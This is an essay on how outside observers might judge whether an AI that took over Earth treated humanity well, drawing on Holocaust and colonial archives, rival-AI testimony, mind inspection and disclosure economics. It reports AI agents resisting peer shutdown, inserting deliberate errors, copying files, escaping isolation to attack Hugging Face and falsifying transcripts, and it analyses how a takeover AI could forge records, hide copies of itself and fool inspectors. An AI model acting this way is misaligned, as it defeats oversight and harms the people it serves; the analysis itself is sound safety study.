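A critic objected that the warning can help only civilizations at roughly humanity's present stage, which may last a couple of centuries, because older ones have either destroyed themselves or learned to look after themselves. The reply was that broadcasting costs so little, and could prevent so much harm, that even a tiny chance of success might justify it. The objection also applies only to the warning. An old and powerful civilization may not need advice about computer viruses, but it could still reward or punish an AI under the rule.

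Others feared that the message would provoke an attack. The post answers that any civilization able to harm Earth has almost certainly noticed the signs of life in its atmosphere already. But a civilization that ignores bacteria might still react to an announcement that humans are about to build something that could destroy it. The post itself says that aliens who are already watching would be unlikely to let humans create such an AI, and might prevent it peacefully or by "total annihilation". Another commenter worried that the message would give aliens the idea of building an artificial mind.

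The post concedes a further drawback to the proposal. If humans later build a trustworthy AI, aliens who took the warning seriously will distrust its messages. The AI could not earn their trust by radio and would have to offer some other proof. The post says that aliens should "somehow" verify who controls Earth, but doesn't explain how.

### Why nobody can recall a transmission

Among the records that people make on purpose, an outgoing radio transmission is the only kind that moves out of the AI's reach forever. The AI can catch a probe, dig up a vault and rewrite a disk, but it can't overtake a signal that has already left. Thin gas in space slows radio waves very slightly, so a laser pulse could in principle gain on them, but by less than a millisecond over 100 light-years at the frequencies planetary radar uses.

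If humans broadcast a record before a takeover, the AI could still send contradictory messages afterwards, including imitations of the original. An observer who didn't know when the takeover happened might not know which broadcasts came from humans, though the earliest would be the safest to trust. Repeating the original broadcast for years would make it more likely that somebody records it.

A hash of the archive is short enough to send to another star, though the archive's trillion web pages are not. At ten bits a second, a 256-bit hash of the whole collection takes 26 seconds to send, and hashes from three different functions take 77. An alien who had kept the hashes could give them to a visitor, who could use them to check any copy of the archive the AI produced. This would work only if the AI preserved the archive, but the AI could not rewrite it without the visitor noticing.

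The visitor would then have a trustworthy picture of humanity up to the date of the transmission. To learn what happened next, it would need a record that someone continued to keep after the takeover.

### The Oyneg Shabes archive

In November 1940 the Germans sealed the Warsaw Ghetto, where they eventually confined over 400,000 Jews. That month the historian Emanuel Ringelblum began organising a secret group to document what was happening. Its members met on Saturdays and called themselves Oyneg Shabes, Yiddish for "joy of the Sabbath". About 60 people took part. They wrote diaries and reports, interviewed refugees, set essay topics for schoolchildren, and collected underground newspapers, ration cards, tram tickets and sweet wrappers. Ringelblum wanted later historians to have the victims' own account in case only the Germans were left to write the history.

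The group buried its papers in three places or stages:

| Buried | Container | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| August 1942 | Ten metal boxes under a school | Searchers found them in September 1946, with water damage |
| February 1943 | Two milk cans under the same school | Building workers found them in December 1950 |
| April 1943 | Unknown, at another address | Nobody has found it, apart from a few burnt pages |

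The recovered papers come to about 35,000 pages. Only three members of the group survived the war. One of them, Hersh Wasser, knew where the first boxes were, and without him the searchers might never have found them in the rubble. A hidden record may never be read if nobody knows where it is, but the persecutor can question anyone who knows.

The Warsaw ghetto archive shows what the Germans did to the Jews there, because its contributors kept writing during the hunger, the epidemics and the deportations. An ordinary baseline made before the war would have shown only that hundreds of thousands of Jews lived in the city. After the war, historians could use the archive to describe the ghetto from the accounts of people who lived there, including their quarrels with the Jewish council and police, instead of depending on German files and the memories of a few survivors.

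Burying records in Warsaw worked partly because the Germans didn't know what to look for, and partly because they lost control of the city in January 1945. An AI might know what to look for and never lose control. It could watch people write, question everyone who might know about a hiding place, and search the ground indefinitely.

Some of the group's work got out of Warsaw before the rest was buried. In January 1942 Szlama Ber Winer escaped from Chełmno, where the SS was murdering Jews in gas vans, and reached the Warsaw ghetto. The group took down his testimony and passed reports of the killings to the Polish underground, which sent information to London. On 26 June 1942 Ringelblum noted with pride that British radio had broadcast news of the fate of Polish Jews. He hoped this might save hundreds of thousands of lives. Less than a month later, the Germans began deporting the ghetto's inhabitants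 to the Treblinka death camp.

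## Rival AIs as witnesses and direct inspection of the AI

The Oyneg Shabes archive is valuable because its contributors kept writing after the Germans had taken control. A second AI on Earth could keep the same kind of record of what the first one did. An observer might also try to inspect the first AI's mind directly instead of relying on records.

### What a rival could record

A rival AI on Earth sees events without light delay, and it may have cameras and meters indoors, where telescopes can't see. Suppose it runs the power stations that supply a city the first AI has just seized. It could notice that the flats had stopped using electricity for cooking and radio the meter readings into space the same evening. The first AI could not recall that transmission, even if it destroyed the rival a week later.

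There may never be such a rival. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is hard to predict whether several AIs of similar ability will coexist or one will pull ahead and control the world. Several AIs might also build a single successor to represent all their goals, or merge their minds to avoid competing. For an observer, a merger is almost as bad as the rival's destruction, because the merged AI inherits both sets of memories and has only one reputation to protect.

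A surviving rival may not have recorded how the first AI treated humans. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that takes what humans own won't look like a thief to other AIs, just as a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn doesn't look like a thief to other people. If they are right, the rival may have had little reason to record what happened to humans. It might have precise records of the first AI's weapons and none of how people lived.

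### How much agreement is worth

Suppose several rivals survive, and all of them tell a visitor that the AI was kind. In this made-up example, each rival would say so 90% of the time about a kind AI and 20% of the time about a cruel one. If their errors are independent, each report has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, and the ratios multiply. Now add a 5% chance that a cruel AI has corrupted all the rivals at once, so that every one of them praises it. For n unanimous reports:

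likelihood ratio = 0.9ⁿ ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ)

The table shows how confident the visitor should be that the AI was kind, starting from even odds.

| Rivals who all report kindness | If their errors are independent | With a 5% chance of shared corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 79% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 93% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 92% |
| 10 | practically certain | 87% |

With possible corruption, confidence peaks at four reports, still at about 93%, and then falls. Honest rivals sometimes get things wrong, so ten of them would all praise a kind AI only 35% of the time, and perfect agreement begins to look like a sign of corruption. If nine praise the AI and one accuses it, the ratio jumps to about 100,000, because an AI that had corrupted everybody would not have left a dissenter. (A careful one would, of course, which is why the visitor shouldn't take that figure at face value.)

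Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. They used experiments in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time, and estimated that about 13% of witnesses would pick an innocent suspect. If 1% of line-ups are so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is that bad, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with an old rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty.

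Rival AIs' detailed accounts are more useful than their verdicts. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) points out that two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story can greatly strengthen each other's testimony, since two liars would rarely invent the same thing. For example, two rivals who separately made up an atrocity would be unlikely to both choose a flood from the same dam on the same day. The visitor should therefore question each rival before they can compare notes, though they may have done so centuries ago.

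### Whether AIs make the same mistakes

Rivals can also be wrong together without conspiring. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three AI models from different companies on 568 questions. On a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent witnesses. For the average of n equally reliable estimates whose errors all have correlation r with one another:

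effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

At a correlation of 0.77, three AIs are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand are worth about 1.3. If the correlation is 0.2, a thousand are worth about five.

Taking a vote doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

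A visitor who consults AIs from different makers may still encounter shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with shared characteristics agree more when they are wrong. But two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The paper also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which is worrying for anyone who plans to consult superintelligences. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different ones.

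These studies tested answers to questions, not recordings of events. Training on the same texts can lead two AIs to the same wrong answer, but it won't make two electricity meters record a blackout that never happened. The rivals are more likely to share mistakes when they have to interpret what they recorded, for instance when they judge whether people freely agreed to let the AI alter their minds.

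### Silence and slander

Rival AIs may deliberately protect one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested acted to save another model from shutdown without being asked. They put deliberate errors in their answers, and some copied the other model's files elsewhere. They did this even for a model they recognised as uncooperative, though more often for a cooperative one.

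Rival AIs may also have taken part in the wrongdoing they are asked to testify about. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and many of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, even though they realised it was unethical. An investigator looking for a witness among those agents would have found few that had not taken part.

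An observer could try to break the silence by offering a reward. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a bounty for AI agents that report colluding peers, paid only after an overseer verifies the report. A visitor to Earth could offer the same bounty, but it would need other evidence to verify a rival's report. Paying without checking would encourage rivals to invent crimes.

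A rival may have reason to invent accusations of cruelty if it competes with the AI for territory or trade. Suppose it would accuse a cruel AI 99% of the time and a kind one 80% of the time. Its accusation then lowers a visitor's confidence in the AI's kindness only from 50% to 45%. If the same rival praises the AI, confidence rises to 95%, because it would almost never praise a cruel competitor. An accomplice's confession is strong evidence for the same reason. But a hostile witness can be right, as the Germans were when they announced the discovery of the mass graves at Katyn. They wanted to discredit the Soviet Union, and they correctly blamed it for the killings.

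The AI could also divide its rivals by telling each a different story. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studied how a group can agree on an order when some members are traitors. Suppose a commander tells one lieutenant to attack, and a second lieutenant says he was told to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell which of the other two is lying. Without signatures, a group with m traitors needs at least 3m + 1 members to reach agreement, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. If everyone signs their messages with signatures that can't be forged, the loyal members can agree however many traitors there are.

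Signed messages would therefore let honest rivals prove that the AI had told them different stories. The agents in the Hugging Face incident developed their own signing scheme after some of them encountered impersonators. But a signature proves only who sent a message, and an AI that captured a rival could take its secret key and sign anything in its name.

### Reading the AI's mind

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs may have better ways to decide whom to trust, such as inspecting each other's minds. If that proved too hard, AIs might redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or two AIs might jointly oversee the construction of a third that both trusted to represent their interests. Yudkowsky and Soares think that being able to guarantee deals would be worth the trouble.

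If an observer can read what an AI wants now, it has much less reason to ask how the AI treated its creators when deciding whether to trade with it. An AI might have killed eight billion people who had nothing to bargain with, and still sincerely intend to keep every bargain with other AIs. An accurate reading of its mind would show a reliable trading partner. Observers who want to punish the AI, perhaps to deter others, would still need to know how it treated its creators.

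Open-source game theory studies what happens when agents can read each other's programs. In a standard example, two programs each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. Without inspection, a program always scores more by defecting. With inspection, a program called DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. No other program can exploit DupocBot, because a valid proof is never wrong about what the other program will do.

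Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied programs that can inspect each other only partly. They proved that if each side can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither could inspect the other.

Their experiments with eight simple programs found a sharp threshold for cooperation. In one set of runs, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that they faced a suitable partner. When inspection removed 47% of the uncertainty about the other program's identity, every stable outcome was mutual defection, but at 48%, full cooperation became stable. Programs that demanded certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate. These thresholds probably don't carry over to superintelligences, but the theorem about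 undetectable swaps is more general and describes what a deceptive AI would try to do.

*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* suggests, in its reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, that an AI that agreed to mutual inspection would risk exposing its own weaknesses and might be dealing with an unfamiliar AI advanced enough to display a trustworthy mind while hiding what it really wants. It might therefore distrust whatever the other AI showed it and look to living creators as evidence instead.

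The point about exposure is persuasive, at least for a first meeting. The point about deception also weakens the post's proposal, because an AI that can fake an entire mind for an expert inspector can presumably stage a contented village. The two sides might reduce the exposure by jointly building an AI that examines both minds, answers one agreed question and then deletes itself. But each side would have to check the design, and the more capable side could hide a flaw in it.

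Mind-reading could also make witnesses less reliable. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation between programs as a model of collusion against an overseer, and in their experiments greater transparency generally led to more cooperation. Rival AIs that could read each other's minds would see which of them was about to talk, so they could enforce a pact of silence before any visitor arrived.

### A mind that has changed since

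Even a perfect inspection reveals only the mind the AI has when it is inspected. Suppose an AI kills everybody in its first year. A thousand years later, it detects an approaching ship and rewrites itself to love all living creatures. Visitors from the ship who inspect the AI will find no malice, because the rewrite removed it.

An AI would usually have a reason not to do this permanently, since its new self would stop pursuing its old goals. A temporary change would suit it better, and it could arrange one by hiding a copy of its old mind with instructions to restore it after the visitor left. A visitor who wanted a lasting agreement would have to search for such copies and keep checking the AI for as long as the agreement ran.

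*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes pairs of programs that have no incentive to modify themselves when they can read each other's code. This could help keep an AI honest while another AI is reading it. But before that inspection begins, the AI could already have replaced the mind that dealt with its creators.

The visitor could search the AI's memory for the killing, but the AI keeps that record too. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents tried to alter records of their own conduct. They wrongly believed that an automatic grader would search their transcripts for cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsifications they noticed were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule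 out subtler falsifications.

The investigators had two advantages over a visitor to Earth. OpenAI kept the transcripts outside the agents' working environments, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent had rewritten its earlier entries. They also had a separate copy of the message board, from which they picked 100 messages at random. After looking for the matching actions in the transcripts, they concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. After a takeover, only a rival or somebody off the planet could hold outside copies like these.

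But the investigators could not read millions of words unaided, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not be sure that it had never misled them. An alien would be in a worse position if it needed the AI's help to interpret the AI's own mind.

An AI that deletes its memory of learning something might still keep the knowledge. If it can predict to the minute how long people survive in a sealed building but has no memory of learning this, an inspector should ask where the knowledge came from. It could have come from a simulation or an old medical journal, so the knowledge alone would not prove that the AI had harmed anyone.

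### Judging by how such AIs usually behave

An observer with no trustworthy witness and no view of the AI's mind could still use theory to estimate the chance that the AI was kind. The observer might simulate 10,000 civilizations that resemble humanity and count how many of the resulting AIs spare their creators. If 1,000 do, the observer has reason to start with 10% confidence that the AI on Earth was kind.

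That 10% is a base rate, the frequency of something in a whole group, so it is the same for every AI in it. An observer that relied on the base rate alone would treat the 1,000 kind AIs the same as the 9,000 cruel ones, and no AI could earn better treatment by being kind. Even if the observer calculated the rate from 1,000 real AIs whose conduct it somehow knew, one AI's decision to be kind would raise the rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. An AI that follows functional decision theory might still care about its effect on the rate, because it would also be choosing for all the similar AIs in the group.

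A base rate is more useful as a starting point for weighing other evidence. The hostile rival's praise has a likelihood ratio of 20, so it raises an observer's probability from 50% to 95%, but from 10% to only 69% and from 1% to only 17%.

The observer could also narrow the group, for example to AIs that competing companies trained on their creators' writing. This would make the estimate more relevant, but the observer would need to know more about what happened on Earth, and the AI may be the source of that information. If the observer kept narrowing the group, it would eventually be simulating this particular AI as it decided what to do with humanity. It would need the AI's program as it was at the takeover, before any rewriting, and a detailed account of the situation the AI faced. A rival that had stolen a copy of the program could supply part of this. Even then, the decision might have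 depended on small accidents that nobody recorded. If the simulated AI spared its creators in seven runs out of ten, the observer would still have only a base rate, though now for a single AI.

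## What a missing record tells an observer

When a care home manager tells an inspector that there is no logbook, how suspicious the inspector should be depends on whether a good manager would have had one to show. Economists have studied the same problem for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Much of what they found also applies to an AI that cannot or will not show an observer how it treated its creators.

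### When silence amounts to a confession

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) uses the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold from 0 to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them, and they can check any claim afterwards by opening the box. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have charged more by promising at least seven. A seller who promises nothing presumably has an empty box. Even a seller with no competitors therefore does best to reveal the exact number.

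Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same for a salesman who can withhold data but can't misreport it. The buyer does best to treat whatever the salesman leaves out as bad news, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

Suppose that kind, neglectful and cruel AIs are equally common. An observer would offer a kind AI a deal worth 90, a neglectful one a deal worth 30, and a cruel one nothing. If the observer can't tell them apart, it offers the average, which is 40. Each AI has a complete record of its conduct, which it can show or withhold but not alter.

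1. If every AI stayed silent, the observer would offer each of them 40.
2. A kind AI can get 90 by showing its record, so it does.
3. That leaves only neglectful and cruel AIs silent, so the offer to a silent AI falls to 15.
4. A neglectful AI can get 30 by showing its record, so it does too.
5. Only cruel AIs are still silent, and the observer offers them nothing.

The AIs don't have to take these steps one at a time, because each can work out in advance where they lead. Economists call the process unravelling.

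This process can stop early if proof takes a lot of resources, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in a summary of earlier work. If showing a record used up resources worth 20, a neglectful AI would keep only 10 of its 30, so it would do better to stay silent along with the cruel AIs and collect 15.

An observer may also have too little time to examine everything. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and the salesman picks the most favourable. If an AI chooses 100 diaries for an observer out of a million, the observer should assume that the other 999,900 are no better than the worst of the 100. The observer should also insist on dates. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) finds that people with undated good evidence may hold it back so that they can present it later as new.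 An AI could likewise save footage of a happy village and show it in a later century, after conditions had worsened.

### When the record may have been lost

Milgrom noted that his main result assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) study company managers who may have no news to report. Investors can't distinguish such a manager from one who is hiding bad news, so managers with bad news can safely keep quiet. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, adds that the same reasoning covers a manager who knows the news but can't prove it. An AI that treated its creators well but lost its archive in a fire is in the same position as that manager.

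Suppose accidents destroy 30% of all records, however the AI behaved. With 100 AIs of each type, the outcome is as follows.

| Type of AI | Shows its record | Silent because the record is lost | Silent by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Neglectful | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Cruel | 0 | 30 | 70 |

Of the 160 silent AIs, 100 are cruel, 30 are neglectful and 30 are kind. The average value of a deal with them is (100 × 0 + 30 × 30 + 30 × 90) ÷ 160, or 22.5. A neglectful AI with an intact record still prefers to show it and get 30. But the 70 cruel AIs that could have shown a record now get 22.5 instead of nothing, because the observer can't tell them from the 90 that had no record to show. For the same reason, the 30 silent kind AIs get 22.5 instead of 90.

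A missing record is still evidence here, since it raises the chance that an AI was cruel from 33% to 62.5%. This evidence weakens as accidents destroy more records. If accidents destroy 60% of records, the observer offers an AI with no record about 32, so neglectful AIs hide their records as well. If accidents destroy 99%, the offer is 39.8, almost the same as the 40 that the observer would offer an AI it knew nothing about. A visitor who arrives after hundreds of millions of years may be close to that case.

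Jung and Kwon describe one way to catch someone who is pretending to have no information. If investors learn bad news from another source, and the manager then produces figures showing that matters are less bad than they feared, the manager must have had the figures all along. Similarly, suppose an AI claims that its archive was lost, and an observer then finds a mass grave. The observer should be wary if the AI now produces a file about an epidemic that would explain the deaths.

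An unlucky AI might try to prove its honesty by publicly giving something up. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) describes an outcome in which managers without information pay a visible cost equal to the average value of a firm, and investors value any silent firm that doesn't pay it at zero. In the example above, an AI without a record would have to give up 40 to receive an offer of 40. This removes the cruel AIs' reason to hide, but the unlucky ones also gain nothing overall.

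All of these results assume that nobody can forge a record. If cruel AIs could always forge a convincing one, they could show it 70% of the time and stay silent 30% of the time, just as kind AIs do. The observer would then learn nothing from either a record or its absence. The models also assume that accidents happen by chance, but an AI can destroy its own record and make the loss look accidental. If observers excused every AI whose archive had visibly flooded, cruel AIs would have a reason to flood theirs.

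### A dismantled Earth and no humans

Suppose a visitor finds machinery built from Earth's atoms and no humans anywhere. The AI has no records of them, or says it has none. It may have killed everybody, but there are at least four innocent explanations.

A natural disaster could have killed people before the AI took the planet apart, but the timing would be suspicious. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years without a disaster wiping them out. If such disasters happened once every 300,000 years on average, the chance of one in the same century as the takeover would be about 1 in 3,000. The explanation would also be less credible if the disaster had left no trace on the Moon, such as debris from a huge impact on Earth or radioactive iron from a nearby exploding star. The AI would also have to explain why it didn't deflect an asteroid or move anyone to safety.

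A more plausible explanation is that humans destroyed themselves in a war, because they have the weapons and might use them to stop an AI or to fight over who controlled it. But a war excuses the AI only if it happened before the takeover, since an AI in control of Earth could presumably have prevented one. Even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors in remote places, so the explanation must also cover what happened to them. And if the AI started the war by forging orders or messages, which it might have done, the explanation would be false even though the bomb craters were genuine.

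People might have chosen to become something else, such as minds running on computers. In that case they, or their descendants, should still be around to ask. If the visitor can't find them, the AI must also explain where they went. It would also be hard to believe that everyone agreed to change. If 99.9% of eight billion people wanted to, eight million would have refused, and a kind AI would have left them somewhere to live.

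Finally, humanity may have lived well for a million years and then died out, as most species do, and its records then slowly decayed. The visitor can test this by dating what remains. Cosmic rays produce rare isotopes in any exposed surface, so the visitor could estimate how long the AI's machinery had been in open space. If it had been there for only 5,000 years, the records did not have millions of years to decay. It would count just as strongly against this explanation if the AI still had its mineral surveys of Mars from the century of the takeover but nothing about the people alive at the time, since there is no reason to expect decay to destroy only the records about people.

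None of these tests would be conclusive, because the AI could also have falsified the debris on the Moon or deleted the surveys of Mars.

### Whether a kind AI would have kept records

To judge how strongly a missing record suggests cruelty, an observer needs some idea of how likely a kind AI would be to leave one. Suppose a cruel AI never leaves a record. If a kind AI fails to leave one only 5% of the time, a missing record is 20 times as likely with a cruel AI as with a kind one. If a kind AI fails 80% of the time, it is only 1.25 times as likely.

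A kind AI would have good reasons to keep careful records. Storage would take up a trivial share of its resources, most people want to be remembered, and it would need detailed information about people to look after them well. But it might also delete the data of people who asked it to, keep no records because it believed nobody would ever come to read them, or lose its archive in a war with another AI. Keeping an archive readable for 100 million years would take continual copying, and an AI with no use for the archive might eventually stop copying it.

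How much a missing record counts against an AI depends largely on the AI's motive. An AI that spared humans to impress later observers would gain nothing from kindness that nobody could verify, so it had strong reason to keep several archives in different places, and the absence of any records counts heavily against it. But an AI that simply cared about people might never have thought about an audience. An observer who treats every missing record as evidence of guilt therefore risks being hardest on the AIs that were kind for the best reasons.

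A kind AI that deleted records to protect privacy could still have kept a list of what it deleted, when and why. The list would be more convincing if somebody outside the AI's control had received a copy at the time.

### Aktion 1005

Aktion 1005 was a secret Nazi operation to dig up and burn the bodies of people whom the Germans and their helpers had murdered, most of them Jews. Its head was Paul Blobel, an SS officer who had organised the massacre of 33,771 people at Babi Yar, a ravine in Kyiv.

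Yad Vashem's *Aktion 1005* dates the start of the operation to destroy evidence of the killings to June 1942, but Angrick, in *Operation 1005*, thinks it began by late March. He suggests that the most important trigger may have been the arrival in London that month of detailed reports about the Chełmno death camp. The Oyneg Shabes group in Warsaw had been passing on reports of this kind. If he is right, the victims' testimony helped to alert the world but also gave the killers a reason to start destroying evidence.

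At Chełmno, Blobel first tried burning bodies with incendiary bombs. These set fire to the forest, so his men changed to pyres built on railway tracks, and used machines to grind up the bones. They forced prisoners, mainly Jews, to do the work and then murdered them. The SS used code words in its messages, calling a mass grave a "deposit" and the number of bodies burned the "cloud height". In a 1947 affidavit, *Evidence by Blobel on the Burning of Bodies*, Blobel stated that his orders had forbidden any correspondence about the task.

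The killers had the exposure of the Soviet massacre at Katyn in mind. When prisoners at Bochnia in Poland assumed they would be burying the dead, an SS man told them that the Germans didn't want another Katyn. At Belaya Tserkov in Ukraine, one unit came to burn the bodies of 90 Jewish children, and its commander spread a rumour that his men were looking for Soviet mass graves in connection with Katyn.

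The operation created new evidence. Angrick cites the delivery of three flamethrowers and an increase in chlorine orders from 1.6 tonnes in late March 1942 to 13 tonnes in late June. The operation also created new witnesses, because a few of the about 300 prisoners whom the SS forced to work at Babi Yar escaped and described on Radio Moscow what they had seen. Blobel's men could not open some graves before the German retreat put them out of reach.

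The Nuremberg Military Tribunal observed that the effort to destroy the graves was not part of the charges, but that it helped show whether the executioners thought they had done something culpable. This inference is reasonable, although the effort shows most clearly that the killers expected other people to condemn them. An AI with no sense of guilt could also expect condemnation.

Aktion 1005 hid many details of the genocide but not the genocide itself. According to Yad Vashem, it made the victims harder to count and helped Holocaust deniers. Angrick writes that for many killing sites, historians know only that the dead included men, women and children, and often can't find the exact location. They know little even about how the SS organised the work around Krakow, because officials destroyed the documents or never wrote any.

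An AI could clear graves with machines, which would not escape and describe the work as some of Blobel's prisoners did.

### Operation Legacy

As Britain withdrew from its colonies, officials there decided which files the new governments should see. Historians call the removal and destruction of the rest Operation Legacy. *Destroying and Doctoring the Empire's Past* (Hurst, 2025) describes officials burning files in India and Malaya, throwing them into Lake Victoria in Uganda, and dumping them in the South China Sea off Sarawak. Officials altered other files before handing them over, and sent about 20,000 files to Britain, where the government kept them at Hanslope Park, a secure site near Milton Keynes.

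Some officials also tried to hide the gaps. In Kenya, they were instructed to insert dummy files to keep the numbering continuous. In *Dirty Documents and Illegible Signatures* (2024), Hebert argues that officials in several colonies doctored files to hide the difference between Britain's stated ideals and its colonial violence, though he accepts that the evidence is limited.

For decades the British government denied having the files at Hanslope Park. They came to light during a lawsuit by elderly Kenyans seeking compensation for torture and ill-treatment during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s. Their lawyers had made three freedom of information requests in 2005 and 2006 without learning that the files existed. According to History Workshop, three historians then found papers in Kenya's national archives proving that officials had chosen files for transfer and that London had received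 them. In 2011 the Foreign Office admitted having the files and said it had misplaced and forgotten them. The first batch opened to the public on 18 April 2012, as the government announced in Hansard's *Public Records (Colonial Documents)* (2012).

Some Foreign Office staff may really have forgotten, as the Foreign Office said. But outsiders could not have tested that explanation, or even known there was anything to explain, from the British government's silence alone. They needed papers in an archive the government did not control.

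Nobody knows exactly what the officials destroyed, but Hebert puts the number of files in the millions. The National Archives says that some destruction records survive. It also says that officials withheld papers that might expose intelligence sources, but destroyed a great many others that they thought would be of no value to the new government. A missing file is therefore ambiguous, since it could have described a beating or a routine order for stationery.

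Other sources fill part of the gap. OUPblog reports that traces of colonial violence survive in the archives of many institutions and individuals, including in letters that soldiers sent home. More official papers may exist. A document from British Guiana suggests that officials could destroy certain files because there were copies in England, but Carleton University notes that nobody has released them. The inquiry into the hidden colonial files also led to an inventory of other Foreign Office papers at Hanslope Park, and Banton, a former archivist, calls their extent shocking.

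The released collection contains none of the Hong Kong colonial government's files, but Hurst found no evidence that officials burned these too. Officials left nearly all the originals in Hong Kong when Britain handed it to China in 1997, and about 88,000 files, most of them copies, are at Hanslope Park. Those files are still closed to the public, and Britain has agreed to consult Beijing before it opens any of them.

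## Whether reputation survives when the judged agent edits the record

For almost fifty years after Kenya became independent, the British government lost little by hiding its colonial files, because outsiders could not show that the files existed. An AI deciding how to treat its creators would similarly have to weigh what it would give up by treating them well against the chance that anyone could later tell whether it had.

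### What makes kindness worth its price

Suppose the AI makes one decision at the takeover. It can spare humanity and treat people well, or it can kill everyone and cover this up. The choice depends on four numbers:

- *k*, the cost of kindness, as a share of all the resources the AI could ever control
- *f*, the cost of cruelty with a cover-up, also as a share of those resources
- *m*, the probability that an observer turns up and judges the AI
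- *L*, the share of its resources that the AI loses if the observer condemns it

If the AI is kind, it pays *k*, and the observer may still condemn it by mistake. If it is cruel, it pays *f*, and the observer may see through the cover-up. The expected costs are:

kindness: *k* + *m* × *L* × (chance that the observer condemns a kind AI)

cruelty: *f* + *m* × *L* × (chance that the observer condemns a cruel AI)

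Kindness is therefore worth its price only if:

*k* − *f* ≤ *m* × *L* × discriminating power

Discriminating power is the chance that the observer condemns a cruel AI minus the chance that it wrongly condemns a kind one.

Suppose that looking after the residents properly would cost the manager of the care home £100,000, while neglecting them and hiding it would cost £20,000. There is a 50% chance of an inspection, and the fine for failing is £400,000. Neglect saves £80,000, and the chance of inspection times the fine, *m* × *L*, is £200,000, so good care saves the manager money only if the inspector's discriminating power is above 0.4. An inspector who fails 70% of bad homes and 20% of good ones has a discriminating power of 0.5, which is enough. A harsher inspector who fails 95% of bad homes and 90% of good ones catches more bad managers, but has a discriminating power of only 0.05 and so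 gives them almost no reason to improve.

If an observer condemns kind and cruel AIs equally often, its discriminating power is zero. The AI then runs the same risk whatever it does, no matter how likely the observer is to come or how severe the penalty would be.

Easy faking has this effect whether observers believe every impressive record, and so condemn almost nobody, or distrust them all because they realise any AI could have produced one, and so condemn almost everybody. Once AIs expect observers to ignore records, cruel ones can also stop spending resources on forgeries, so *f* falls to zero and kindness becomes even less worthwhile.

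Making a convincing fake take more resources than real kindness doesn't help much, because the AI could still kill everyone openly and risk the observer's response. Kindness has to be better for the AI than that option too, so *k* can't be more than *m* × *L*, even if the observer never makes a mistake.

### How little the observer would need to detect

Proponents of the argument can reply that kindness would use almost none of an AI's resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would take well under a billionth of what the AI eventually has. The estimate rests on a guess in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that this would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth as well would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

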